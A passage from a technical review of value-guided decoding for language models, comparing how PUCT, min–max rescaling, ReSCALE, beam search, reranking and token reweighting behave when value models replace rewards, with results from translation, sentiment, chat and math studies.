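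The search that started from 0 did not completely collapse into greedy decoding. Greedy decoding, run as one candidate and one simulation per token, had a success rate of 64.06% and a two-word diversity of only 0.04. One possible reason for the difference is that some values were negative, since starting at 0 would then encourage exploration. It is also unclear why the values were so large. Liu and colleagues point to PPO implementation choices such as whitening, but they had turned whitening off for these sentiment models.

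Flattening the policy's probabilities also increased exploration and raised success. With 10 simulations per token and children starting at the parent's value, a temperature of 2 raised success from 67.25% to 84.22%, while perplexity rose from 2.32 to 2.68. This gain was larger than the one from changing the starting value, though the search was smaller. Together, the two results suggest that these searches were exploring too little.

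The ablation covers one task with 20-token continuations and only one c_puct setting for the method that worked. It is good evidence that starting at 0 is harmful, but it doesn't show how well the corrected search works when the values are in a different unit. By the identity above, the corrected search still depends on c_puct matching the size of the differences between values.

The new starting point also introduces the value model's errors. If the output for the parent is 2 points too high relative to its children, every untried child looks 2 points better than it should, and the search spreads its simulations too widely. If the output is too low, the search stays with the first child too long. These errors are usually much smaller than the offset they replace.

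### Rescaling by the range in the tree

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, used a method that removes the unit as well. It keeps track of the lowest and highest Q-values in the search tree and rescales each one:

Q̂(s, a) = ( Q(s, a) − Q_min ) / ( Q_max − Q_min )

Shifting all the values or multiplying them by a positive constant leaves Q̂ unchanged, and c_puct then applies to numbers between 0 and 1. Unvisited children also need a starting value on this scale. Starting them at 0 assumes that each is as bad as the worst branch so far, so the parent's rescaled value is more neutral.

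Outliers are one weakness of this rescaling. Suppose the values in a tree lie between 19 and 21, and the search then finds a strange text that the value model scores at 60. The range grows from 2 to 41, and a gap of 1 between two siblings shrinks from 0.5 to 0.024 after rescaling. That one bad score makes the search follow the policy's probabilities almost everywhere. Schmöcker and colleagues point out that larger trees make this worse, because if Q-values were normally distributed, their range would keep growing as the tree added more of them.

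The method also magnifies noise when the values are close together. Suppose two children have equal probabilities of 0.5 and fixed Q-values of 20.05 and 20.00, the tree has no values outside that range, and c_puct = 1. By the formula, a search without rescaling that has visited each child once returns to the second child in the fourth simulation. With rescaling, the Q-values become 1 and 0, and the search does not return to the second child until the twentieth. If the gap of 0.05 is only prediction error, that error has delayed the return by 16 simulations.

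### Setting the constant from the values observed

Instead of rescaling the values, a program can set the exploration constant from them. Schmöcker and colleagues compared 12 rules for doing this with UCT, which selects the action with the highest

Q_a + λ √( log n / N_a )

where n is the number of visits to the node and N_a is the number of visits to action a. Each rule has the form λ = C × (some measure of the Q-values), where C is a constant that the user still has to choose. If multiplying all the Q-values by m also multiplies the measure by m, the rule does not depend on the unit. MuZero's method is equivalent to using the range.

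Some older rules scaled each action's bonus by its own Q-value. An action with a negative Q-value then gets a negative bonus, and the search ignores it as long as another action has a positive Q-value. Using the absolute value avoids this but gives very bad actions large bonuses. Both rules also depend on where zero is set, unlike rules that use the range or standard deviation.

The rule that did best overall sets λ to C times the standard deviation of all the Q-values in the tree. The program can compute the standard deviation from a running count, sum and sum of squares. Outliers also affect it less than they affect the range. In the earlier example, one value of 60 among 500 raises the standard deviation from about 0.6 to 1.9, while the range grows twentyfold.

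The tests covered 17 single-player planning problems and 11 two-player games, with 100, 500 or 2,500 search iterations. With one setting for all tasks, the standard-deviation rule with C = 2 performed about 40% better on average than a fixed λ of 16, the best fixed value. When Schmöcker and colleagues tuned both methods separately for each task, the advantage was only about 4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding a badly scaled constant, which is the benefit that matters to someone who cannot tune. The rule still led on the two-player games, even though they all had the same reward scale. Schmöcker and colleagues suggest that the spread of Q-values also indicates how much uncertainty remains in the search.

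None of the 28 tasks involved a language model, and the recommended C = 2 would not carry over to PUCT because its bonus is a different size. After 50 visits to the parent and one to the child, UCT's bonus before multiplying by λ is about 2.0. PUCT's is 0.35 for a token with a probability of 0.1, and it varies with that probability. Also, if every child begins at its parent's value, the standard deviation is 0 at the start of a search, so the program needs some other constant until it has enough values.

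Any rule that ignores the values' scale will also magnify noise in a tree of nearly equal values. Such a rule must make the same choices when every value is divided by 1,000, so it cannot dismiss differences for being small. Setting a minimum range or standard deviation would help, but the minimum has to be in the value model's units, so choosing it requires knowing the scale.

One compromise needs no reward, although none of these papers tests it. A user could run the policy on a few hundred prompts, record how much the value model's outputs usually differ between sibling branches, and set c_puct to a fixed multiple of that spread, though the multiple would still be a guess. This would set the scale once for the value model, so the search would not magnify small differences in a tree whose values are nearly equal.

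### Giving each candidate a share of the simulations

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, replaced PUCT altogether. Their method, ReSCALE, adapts a later variant of AlphaZero's search and treats each line of a solution as one step. At the root, the program samples several possible next lines from the policy and gives each one a starting score

f(a) = g(a) + log p(a)

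where g(a) is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Keeping the M candidates with the highest f is equivalent to sampling M of them from the policy without repeats. Sequential Halving then divides the simulations among them. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, there are three rounds of 8 simulations:

1. Each of the 8 candidates gets one simulation, and the program drops the worst four.
2. Each of the remaining 4 gets two simulations, and the program drops the worst two.
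3. Each of the last 2 gets four simulations, and the program keeps the better one.

The program ranks the candidates by f(a) + σ(v), where v is the candidate's mean value and

σ(v) = (50 + highest visit count among the candidates) × v

Below the root, the search selects steps using a softmax of log p + σ(v), with a correction that favours less visited steps. It gives each unvisited step a value that mixes the value network's own estimate with the average value of the step's visited siblings. Like starting Q from V, this keeps the values of unvisited steps at the same level as those of visited ones, so a constant added to all the value model's outputs cancels out.

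The scale of the values affects the ranking, because σ multiplies v by a fixed schedule. After one visit to each candidate, a value difference of 0.1 adds 51 × 0.1 = 5.1 to the better candidate's score, which has the same effect as making its probability under the policy 164 times as high. This is a strong preference when values run from 0 to 1, as they do in ReSCALE. If the values were a hundred times smaller, the difference would shrink to 0.001 and add only about 0.05, so the noise and the policy's probabilities would decide the ranking. If the values were twenty times larger, they alone would decide it.

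Oversized values do less harm here than in PUCT. Every surviving candidate at the root gets the same number of simulations regardless of its value, so the first candidate cannot take all 50. Values in the tens would make the eliminations depend almost entirely on v, but each candidate would still get at least one simulation before the program dropped it. Nothing guarantees this below the root, where selection would become close to greedy.

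Ugadiarov and colleagues compared ReSCALE with the AlphaZero-style search of Wan and colleagues. Both searches used Llama2-7B on two tasks: GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, and Game24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Each accuracy in the table is an average over several settings, with the accuracy of the best setting in brackets.

| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero-style | Game24, ReSCALE |
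|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% (58.8%) | 55.1% (58.6%) | 74.4% (86.7%) | 71.6% (81.2%) |
| Medium | 56.7% (58.3%) | 57.9% (60.2%) | 84.3% (86.2%) | 83.4% (85.9%) |
| Large | 53.6% (55.0%) | 58.4% (59.7%) | 82.9% (84.8%) | 85.3% (85.9%) |

On GSM8K, the small budget was 500 to 2,000 tokens per problem and the large budget was 16,000 to 18,000. The AlphaZero-style search fell from 56.7% accuracy with the medium budget to 53.6% with the large one. Choosing the best of 32 samples with the value network reached about the same accuracy (53.4%) with 3,500 tokens. ReSCALE kept improving from the medium to the large budget. But the highest accuracy on Game24 was 86.7%, from an AlphaZero-style search with the small budget, so a user who can tune the settings may not need ReSCALE on that task. ReSCALE's advantage is that a larger budget did not lower its average accuracy.

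In a separate test on GSM8K with 50 simulations, the full method reached 60.1% accuracy. Replacing Sequential Halving with PUCT at the root lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. Ugadiarov and colleagues also examined trees that had led the AlphaZero-style search to wrong answers, and found that a few branches had received most of the visits. A c_puct constant too small for the values would produce this pattern. However, the budgets they describe differ in tree width, depth and number of simulations, but not in c_puct, so the comparison does not show whether a larger constant would have prevented the decline in accuracy. Errors in the value network can also make accuracy fall as a search grows.

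In the paper, a finished solution receives "the environment reward", which on GSM8K would mean whether the answer is correct. A search that used this reward would be using the answer key, so its accuracy would not show how well it does on new problems.

The evidence suggests that the search did not receive the true reward for finished answers. The experiments follow the set-up of Wan and colleagues, who use the true reward for finished text when it is available and a learned outcome reward model otherwise. The documentation for their code, *TS_LLM* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023), lists GSM8K and Game24 among the tasks where the final reward is assumed to be unknown during search. The ReSCALE paper describes only one scoring network, the value network, which was also used to choose among the 32 samples. The AlphaZero-style search also got worse with more simulations, which should rarely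 happen if a search receives 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The value network probably scored the finished answers, although the paper does not confirm this. If so, the terminal value was better supported by training than in PPO, because the training data included finished answers with targets of 1 or 0.

### Which search rules survive a change of scale

If the constants μ0 and σ0 are lost, V is known only up to a shift and a positive rescaling. An offset that varies between prompts is also a shift, since each search deals with one prompt. But none of the rules here removes the length-dependent offset from whitening.

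Best-of-n with terminal values uses the values only to rank texts, and so does a beam search that keeps the partial texts with the highest values and ignores their probabilities. Changing the values without changing their order does not affect either result.

If a beam search ranks candidates by adding the value to the text's log-likelihood, the ranking depends on the scale of the values. Suppose two candidates have log-likelihoods of −10 and −11 and values of 0.5 and 1.8. Their totals are −9.5 and −9.2, so the second ranks higher. If the values are halved, the totals become −9.75 and −10.1, and the first ranks higher.

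Exponential reweighting multiplies each token's probability by exp(V/τ), where V is the value of the text after that token and τ is a temperature, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding the same constant to every value changes nothing, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. Multiplying every value by a positive constant does change the result, in the same way as dividing τ by that constant. For example, with τ = 1, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and values of 1.0 and 1.5 end up at 48% and 52%. If the values are multiplied by 10, they end up at 1% and 99%.

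A monotone distortion, such as a sigmoid, keeps the order of the values but stretches some gaps more than others. Tree search is sensitive to this because it averages values. If one branch leads to texts worth 0 and 4 and another to two texts worth 1.5, the first has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5. After a sigmoid, the means are 0.74 and 0.82, so the second branch ranks higher. Rescaling by the range or the standard deviation does not restore the original ranking.

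The last column of the table applies to distorting the value model's output, not to distorting the reward before training. Linear normalisation has the same effect at either stage, since the expected value of (r − μ0)/σ0 is the normalised expected reward. With a sigmoid applied before training, the value model learns the average of the transformed rewards, which can rank unfinished texts differently from the average reward, as the two branches above show. A value model trained on a bounded reward such as PAR could therefore change the result of a beam search, even though it would still rank finished texts by their reward if its predictions were accurate.

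The table applies when there is no discounting, Q includes no KL penalties, and the same value model scores finished and unfinished text. Unless otherwise noted, unvisited children in PUCT start at their parent's value.

| Search rule | Same result after a shift of V? | After a positive rescaling? | After a monotone distortion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n on terminal values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
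| Beam search on values alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beam search on log-likelihood plus value | Yes | Only if the value's weight changes to match | No |
| Exponential reweighting of tokens | Yes | Only if the temperature changes to match | No |
| PUCT, unvisited children at 0 | No | Only if c_puct changes to match | No |
| PUCT, unvisited children at the parent's value | Yes | Only if c_puct changes to match | No |
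| PUCT with min–max rescaling | Yes | Yes | No |
| PUCT with c_puct proportional to the standard deviation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gumbel sampling with Sequential Halving, as in ReSCALE | Yes | Only if the schedule in σ changes to match | No |

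## How much is lost by using the value instead of the reward?

The loss from using a value model depends on how well it predicts the reward and on whether the text alone determines the reward, as it does for a sentiment score but not for BLEU. Measuring the loss requires a task where the reward is available, so that the same method can be run with the reward and with the value model. Leblond and colleagues did this for translation, and Liu and colleagues did it for sentiment and chat.

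### Rewards that depend on a hidden reference

Leblond and colleagues tested BLEU and BERTScore, two metrics they call privileged because both need a human reference. BERTScore uses the language model BERT to turn words into vectors, matches each word of the translation with a similar word in the reference, and averages the similarities. They call Multilingual BERTScore unprivileged because it uses the source sentence instead of the reference.

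They trained value networks with different inputs on English–German translations to find out why BLEU was hard to predict. The table gives each network's average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the network saw besides the machine translation | Unfinished translation | Finished translation |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Reference translation | 0.065 | 0.002 |

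During a search, the network's only inputs are the source sentence and an unfinished translation, and with these its error was 0.112. With the source and a finished translation, the error was 0.111, even though there was no text left to predict. The terminal value was therefore hardly more accurate than the value of an unfinished translation. With the reference and a finished translation, the network only had to learn the BLEU formula, and its error was almost zero, so the difficulty lies in judging a translation without the reference.

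The training data probably explain part of this. All the translations came from greedy decoding with one model, so the source and the first half of a translation almost determine the second half. With sampled translations, unfinished text would be harder to score.

Leblond and colleagues also ran MCTS with a "cheating" value network that was given the reference translation. On English–German, greedy decoding scored about 26 BLEU, MCTS with an ordinary value network scored 26.40, and MCTS with the cheating network scored 38.52. When they trained the ordinary network to imitate the cheating network's internal features, its score rose to 27.47. Its gain over greedy decoding was then only about 12% of the cheating network's gain. A score of 38.52 is not a realistic target without the reference, but beam search, which uses no value model, scored 27.75 with less than a tenth of the compute. On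 English–French, MCTS scored 39.12 and beam search 39.24.

On English–French, MCTS scored higher BLEU with a value model trained for Multilingual BERTScore (40.31) than with one trained for BLEU itself (39.67), using a separate policy network and 25 simulations per token. On English–German, the BERTScore model did not do better, and neither model beat beam search. When the reward depends on hidden information, it may therefore help to train the value model on a related quantity that the text determines.

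### Rewards that the text determines

Multilingual BERTScore gives a fairer test of the value network, because the search can also use the metric itself. In the table, every method except greedy decoding and beam search was limited to 50 network calls per token. "Reranking" is best-of-n.

| Method | Scorer | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | None | 82.82 | 84.22 |
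| Beam search | None | 83.40 | 84.48 |
| Beam search with values | Value | 85.10 | 85.80 |
| Reranking | Value | 84.49 | 85.68 |
| Reranking | Metric | 85.11 | 86.12 |
| MCTS | Value | 84.97 | 86.31 |
| MCTS with rollouts | Metric | 85.76 | 86.87 |

Using the value instead of the metric lowered MCTS's score by 0.79 points on English–German and 0.56 on English–French. The value-guided search kept 73% of the metric-guided search's gain over greedy decoding on English–German and 79% on English–French. These figures probably overstate the loss with equal compute, because the metric-guided search's rollouts need more compute.

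Reranking is a cleaner test of the terminal value because, whether it uses the value or the metric, it only chooses among finished translations. A single sample scored 81.77 on English–German and 82.94 on English–French. Reranking by value achieved 81% and 86%, respectively, of the gain over these scores that reranking by the metric achieved. Unlike a PPO value model, the value network had been trained on finished texts.

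The search rules mattered more than the choice of scorer. Under the usual rules, which average the values and choose the most visited token, MCTS scored only 83.76 on English–German. Backing up the highest value and choosing the token with the highest value raised this to 84.97. For BLEU, the same change lowered the score from 27.47 to 25.52. Averaging protects a search from single bad predictions, which helps more when the value network is poor.

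Values also worked badly without the policy's probabilities. On the English–French pair, beam search scored 84.41 when it ranked by probability alone, 85.55 when the value had 95% of the weight, and 79.30 when it ranked by value alone. Ranking by value alone gave worse translations here than ignoring the values, even though it avoids the problem of unknown scale.

The quality of the value network also determined whether more compute helped. These are English–French results:

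| Calls per token | BLEU, MCTS by value | Multilingual BERTScore, MCTS by value | Multilingual BERTScore, reranking by value | Multilingual BERTScore, reranking by metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.16 | 84.22 | 82.97 | 82.94 |
| 10 | 38.96 | 85.76 | 85.07 | 85.35 |
| 50 | 38.95 | 86.31 | 85.68 | 86.12 |
| 100 | 38.84 | 86.51 | 85.95 | 86.44 |
| 300 | 37.70 | 86.66 | 86.33 | 86.90 |

For BLEU, the search peaked at 39.12 with 25 calls and fell below greedy decoding at 300. BERTScore, the other privileged metric, followed the same pattern. For Multilingual BERTScore, the value-guided search levelled off without falling, and reranking by the metric overtook it at 200 calls. The gap between reranking by the metric and reranking by the value grew from 0.28 points with 10 samples to 0.57 with 300, but reranking by the value kept about 85% of the gain throughout.

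These numbers measure performance on the metric, not translation quality. On English–German, the human reference translations scored 81.36, lower than greedy decoding. Leblond and colleagues observed that optimising Multilingual BERTScore encouraged word-for-word translation and eventually made the text less natural.

### PPO value models on four tasks

Liu and colleagues tested value models that were by-products of PPO. Their baseline was ordinary sampling from the same policy. They also ran best-of-n with the value model as the scorer, using 50 samples for sentiment and 20 for toxicity.

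| Task | Policy | Measure | Sampling | Best-of-n by value | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | GPT-2-large | Success rate | 52.44% | 51.47% | 86.72% |
| Negative sentiment | GPT-2-large | Success rate | 65.28% | 65.62% | 91.09% |
| Reducing toxicity | GPT-2-large | Highest toxicity in 25 samples, averaged over prompts | 0.188 | 0.178 | 0.124 |
| Background knowledge | T5-large | Accuracy of the question-answering model | 58.69% | Not run | 59.11% |
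| Helpful and harmless chatbot | LLaMA-7B | Average reward | 1.718 | Not run | 1.753 |

**Sentiment.** The prompts came from web text with the opposite sentiment to the target, and the policy wrote up to 20 tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each of 400 pairs of continuations. When the target was positive, they found the PPO-MCTS text more positive in 49% of comparisons and the sampled text more positive in 27%. When the target was negative, the corresponding figures were 47% and 29%. Liu and colleagues write that the method maintained topicality, but the workers preferred the sampled text on topicality by 44% to 37% for positive targets and 50% to 30% for negative ones. The automatic measures of fluency and diversity did not capture this drop in topicality.

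PPO-MCTS reduced the toxicity score by 34%, while choosing the best of n samples by value reduced it by 5%. Crowdworkers found the PPO-MCTS text less toxic in 27% of comparisons and the sampled text less toxic in 19%. They rated the two equally fluent and the PPO-MCTS text slightly more on topic.

**Background knowledge** is the only one of these tasks where a user could not have computed the reward. The question-answering model was right 55.07% of the time without background statements and 58.69% of the time with statements sampled from the PPO policy. PPO-MCTS added another 0.42 points. This gain was small, but accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, by 0.25 to 0.65 points. Liu and colleagues describe the gain as a 12% increase in usefulness, since the benefit of the statements rose from 3.62 to 4.04 points. They did not run a search with the true reward, so the loss from using the value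 is unknown.

The chatbot results allow a direct comparison between the value and the reward. When Liu and colleagues used the reward model instead of the value model in MCTS, the average reward was 1.700, lower than the 1.718 from ordinary decoding. With the value model it was 1.753, and people preferred these replies to the ordinary ones by 5 percentage points. The reward model therefore guided the search badly, even though it also scored the finished replies.

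Both networks in the chatbot comparison were based on LLaMA-7B, and the value model was initialized from the reward model, so architecture cannot explain the result. A more likely reason is that the reward model was trained only on finished replies. *Merge and Guide* (2025) also uses value models for guided decoding, on the grounds that reward models trained on complete responses give lower and less accurate scores to unfinished ones. But the differences in average reward in the chatbot comparison are small, and Liu and colleagues don't report how uncertain those differences are.

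### Does the value model rank finished texts badly but guide unfinished ones well?

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison on positive sentiment. "Stepwise" means the program scores the most probable next tokens with the value model, then samples one according to those scores, without building a tree.

| Method | Scorer | Success rate | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|---|
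| Sampling | None | 52.44% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-n | Value | 51.47% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-n | Reward | 72.16% | 3.58 |
| Stepwise | Value | 62.47% | 4.94 |
| MCTS | Reward | 81.00% | 3.80 |
| MCTS | Value | 86.72% | 3.42 |

Using the reward scored more than 20 points higher than using the value in best-of-n, but almost 6 points lower in MCTS. For these particular models, the evidence supports the interpretation that the value model ranks finished texts poorly but guides unfinished ones well, though the comparison is less straightforward than it looks.

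The failure on finished texts is hard to dispute because it occurred for both sentiments. A constant error in the terminal value would not change the ranking, so it cannot be the cause. The value model is very unlikely to have started from the reward classifier's weights, since the classifier was a different kind of network, and PPO did not train the value model on complete texts. The terminal value therefore had no direct source of information about the reward.

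In the translation results, a value network trained on finished text kept more than 80% of the gain from reranking, so this is not a general weakness of value models. Liu and colleagues do not report choosing among the samples by the value one token before the end, which PPO did train. That test would be useful because, if it worked, only the untrained final output would be at fault.

Best-of-n selection using the reward succeeded only 72% of the time, which is puzzling. If each of the 50 samples had an independent 52% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and selecting by reward should find it. Success may have depended heavily on the prompt, so that all 50 samples failed for many prompts, or the score used for selection may have differed from the final measure. Either way, a perfect scorer might not have done much better than 72% with these samples, whereas MCTS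 can build texts that the policy would rarely sample.

The value model's lead over the reward in MCTS is less certain. PPO values can be in the tens, and the classifier's scores were probably much smaller. Liu and colleagues do not report adjusting c_puct when they switched scorers. If they kept it at 8, the search with the reward would have followed the exploration bonus too closely. That search produced more diverse and less fluent text than the value-guided search, which fits this explanation. Some of the 6-point gap may therefore come from the scale of the scores rather than the classifier's difficulty with unfinished text.

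Liu and colleagues used the terminal value in the sentiment search, but the search's 86.72% result is weak evidence that the terminal value is a good substitute for the reward. The search trees were shallow and would have contained few finished texts until the last few tokens, so the search could have achieved that result even with a poor terminal value. Best-of-n, by contrast, depended completely on the terminal value.

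The stepwise result also limits how much of the success can be attributed to the value model. The stepwise method used it to score the same kind of unfinished text, but success was only 62.47% and the text was much less fluent. On the chatbot task, the stepwise method cut the average reward to 0.895, about half that of ordinary decoding. As in translation, the values had to be combined with the policy's probabilities to keep the text sensible. The values may also help less on harder tasks, since *VinePPO* found that PPO value networks often estimate the expected return poorly in tasks that require long reasoning.

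### Search compared with longer training

Developers who still have the reward can instead train the policy for longer. The sentiment models had trained for 100 PPO steps. After 400 more steps, sampling reached 75.50% success on positive sentiment, and after 900 more it reached 86.34%. That nearly matches the 86.72% from PPO-MCTS, but perplexity rose to 4.12, compared with 3.42 for PPO-MCTS. Adding MCTS to the policy trained for 400 more steps raised its success to 96.16%, with a perplexity of 3.72.

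Longer training has a one-time cost, while search slows down every token. Smaller searches were faster but gave up some of the gain:

| Simulations and candidates per token | Success rate | Perplexity | Approximate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.09% | 2.60 | 10 times |
| 10 | 79.00% | 2.85 | 20 times |
| 20 | 82.91% | 3.08 | 40 times |
| 50 | 86.72% | 3.42 | 100 times |

For a service that writes a lot of text, training longer would take much less compute than search, if the loss of fluency is acceptable. Search makes more sense when the user has the policy and the value model but cannot continue training.

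### What happens as the value model gets noisier

Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, varied the quality of the value model directly. For English–French translation, they computed its score from two references:

value = λ × BLEU against the true reference + (1 − λ) × BLEU against an unrelated reference

With λ = 0.99 the value was almost perfect, and with λ = 0.01 it was almost useless. A second task, writing non-toxic text with GPT-2, used a toxicity classifier saved at several points in its training. The experiments compared ordinary beam search, beam search with values, and MCTS with 50 simulations per token.

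With a useless value model, the value-guided methods did about as well as ordinary beam search, and they overtook it once the values contained some signal. With accurate values, beam search with values produced almost perfect outputs, while MCTS levelled off lower. MCTS also took about 41 GPU-hours on translation, compared with 4 for beam search with values. It is unclear why MCTS levelled off, but Leblond and colleagues' results suggest that averaging may hold a search back when its values are good.

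The robustness to noise came from tuning. At each noise level, Josifoski and colleagues tried several settings on 80 examples with known scores and kept the best. For translation, the tuned beam search gave the value a weight of 0.99 when it was accurate and 0.25 when it was nearly random. A user without the reward cannot tune this way, and might keep relying on a value model that gives no useful signal.

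The artificial noise may also be easier to handle than a trained network's errors. The noise favours words from an unrelated sentence, which the translation model would rarely propose. But a trained value model can overrate text that the policy is likely to write, and then the policy's probabilities do little to steer the search away from it.

### Choosing finished answers by value

Josifoski and colleagues judged that both value-guided methods needed too much computation for large general-purpose models, because every token required many calls to the language model. That judgement no longer holds for searches that choose between whole steps instead of tokens. *KARL* searches this way and found that a value model built on a 4-billion-parameter language model was large enough to steer the agent.

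*KARL* also uses the value model to score finished runs. It either keeps the highest-valued run or takes a value-weighted vote among the final answers. The value model in the sentiment experiment failed at this task, but that failure does not apply to value models in general.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, report the effect of choosing finished answers by value. They trained small models to solve mathematics problems in steps, optionally running Python code. The value model is a single extra output layer on the language model. It is trained to predict a measure of progress that is near 0 at the prompt and equals 1 at a correct answer, based on distances between the model's internal representations. The value model therefore has a meaningful target for finished answers, though it does not predict the expected return. At test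 time, they run MCTS and return the finished answer with the highest predicted value.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school math competition, rose from about 30% with one simulation to a reported 56.7% with 128. Accuracy on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, rose from about 75% to 88%. Most of the improvement came within the first 16 simulations. The MATH-500 result is more reliable because the AIME set has only 30 problems. Its 56.7% is 17 correct answers, with a standard error of about 9 points.

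The same search helped less on OlympiadBench, where it raised accuracy from 38.0% to 40.0%, still below the 41.3% that the original model achieved with code. Xia and colleagues attribute this partly to their training problems, whose answers were all integers, whereas Olympiad answers often contain symbols such as π or square roots.

The paper also does not make clear whether the test-time search ran without the reward. During training, the search backs up only the results of an automatic answer checker, and the paper says that test-time search follows the training setup unless it notes otherwise. If the checker was on, it would have steered the search toward branches with correct answers, even though the value model made the final choice. The paper also does not report how often the tree contained a correct answer that the value model did not choose, which is needed to calculate the loss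 from choosing by value.

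## Where does a value model come from, and how accurate is it?

Searching over a recent language model's outputs with a value model usually requires training the value model first. The training loss determines the units of the value model's output and whether that output is meaningful for a complete text.

### Why recent training leaves no value model

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt instead of training a value model. A similar method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of the other responses. *VinePPO* points out that this average estimates only the value of the prompt before the first token. Neither method estimates the value of a partly written response. For example, if two of the seven other responses are correct, the estimate is 0.29 at the first token and still 0.29 just before a correct final answer, when the true value is close to 1.

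In the *VinePPO* experiments, the value network for a 7-billion-parameter model and its optimiser took 112 GB of memory. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Bringing Value Models Back* that accurate value models are also hard to train at this scale, and that simpler methods performed competitively without them.

The agent in *KARL* is one example. Its training algorithm needs a value for each prompt, which it estimates from G responses by the reference policy:

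V̂(x) = β ln( (1/G) Σ exp( r(x, y_i) / β ) )

This estimates the average reward the best policy could get on the prompt, minus its KL penalty. With β = 1 and two correct responses out of eight, the estimate is 0.36, compared with an average reward of 0.25. But it also applies only to the prompt, so to search over partial answers, the developers had to train a separate value model on responses from the finished agent.

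### Predicting the final reward

There are several ways to train a value model without PPO. In the table, r is the terminal reward.

| Method | Target for a partial text | Units of the output | Output on a complete text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | The reward that the response went on to receive | Reward | An estimate of r |
| Bootstrapping | The average prediction one token later | Reward | An estimate of r |
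| Log-probability ratio | None, since it comes from two existing models | Reward divided by the KL coefficient | An estimate of r, shifted and rescaled |
| Aggregate matching | Only the average over all positions has a target | Reward, on average | Not determined |
| Success classifier | Whether the response ended in a correct answer | Probability | The probability that the answer is correct |

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, tested the first two methods. They kept the language model frozen and trained a separate network, which they call a prefix scorer. The regression loss comes from an earlier method called FUDGE:

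L = ½ Σ_t ( V(x, y_≤t) − r(x, y) )²

Here y_≤t is the first t tokens of the response y. Every partial text in a response has the same target, the reward of the finished response. A single target can be far from the true value, but the average squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average outcome. If a partial text leads to a reward of 1 in 30% of continuations and 0 in the rest, the best prediction is 0.3. The responses must be sampled from the frozen model itself, since V is supposed to predict the average reward of that model's continuations.

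The sum includes the complete text, so the terminal value is trained directly on r, unlike in PPO. The targets also contain no KL penalties. The model's output is in the same units as the reward. In one experiment, a response of T tokens received a reward of log(T/1024), so the reward for a 512-token response was −0.69.

The second method, CD-Q, uses the network's own predictions as targets. Before the end of the text, the target is

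v_t = Σ_z p_ref(z | x, y_≤t) V(x, y_≤t, z)

where z runs over the possible next tokens and p_ref is the frozen model's probability. At the end token, the target is r. If the frozen model gives two next tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their current values are −1 and −3, the target is −1.6 regardless of which token the training response contained. Averaging over the possible tokens removes some noise, and the training responses can come from any source. The drawback is that an error in V at one position also distorts the targets for earlier positions.

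CD-Q predicted the length of finished responses much less noisily than regression did. Mudgal and colleagues then sampled K candidates for each short block of text and kept the one with the highest value under CD-Q. With K = 6, this matched the trade-off between length and KL divergence that best-of-n achieved with 50 samples.

Human preferences were harder to predict. On held-out pairs of complete responses, the reward model agreed with the human labels 70.9% of the time, while the two value models, CD-Q and regression, agreed 63.1% and 62.9% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the value models had only about three fifths of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Because the responses were complete, the value models had no further text to predict, so the gap directly measures the accuracy they lose when scoring finished responses. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the loss to noisy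 training data. Choosing blocks by value improved the dialogue responses considerably, but less than best-of-n with the reward model did.

The same value model also worked with two other language models whose responses it had not been trained on. With each, choosing blocks by value did about as well as best-of-n. This is useful when a developer updates the policy often, although in principle each policy has its own value function.

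### Reweighting the next token

A value model can also guide generation without any search tree. Mudgal and colleagues sample each token from

p(z | s) ∝ p_ref(z | s) exp( λ V(s, z) )

where s is the text so far and V(s, z) is the value after adding token z. This maximises λ times the expected gain in value minus the KL divergence for that token. It is the exponential reweighting described earlier, with λ in place of 1/τ.

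In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) use the same formula. They train the value model on responses from the frozen policy, with targets that blend the final reward and the value model's own predictions from later in the response. They argue that this is easier than PPO, where the value model has to follow a policy that keeps changing. To save computation, they evaluate only the k most probable tokens and give every other token the average of those k values.

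On a summarisation task with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy, GPT-4 preferred value-augmented sampling to PPO in 60% of comparisons, and to PPO with MCTS using the same amount of computation in 57%. Against best-of-128 the result was almost even, at 49%, but value-augmented sampling needed at most a sixth of the computation. The MCTS comparison covers only one small search, with 11 simulations per token, but it suggests that a value model for a frozen policy can work better than a tree search on PPO's values.

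Han and colleagues present the formula as the optimal policy for whole responses, but it is optimal only one token at a time. Suppose token A always leads to a reward of 0.5, and token B leads to 0 or 1 equally often. Both have an average value of 0.5, so reweighting by average value leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The value formula in *KARL*, applied after each token with β = 0.1, gives 0.5 for A and 0.93 for B. If A and B start out equally likely, the best policy for whole responses prefers B by about 74 to 1, because it can make the later tokens that lead to a reward of 1 more likely. Mudgal and colleagues claim optimality only for the token-by-token objective.

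Sometimes nobody needs to train a value model at all. If p* is a model that developers tuned for a reward and p_ref is the model they started from, then for an optimally tuned p*

log( p*(y_≤t | x) / p_ref(y_≤t | x) ) = V*(x, y_≤t) − V*(x)

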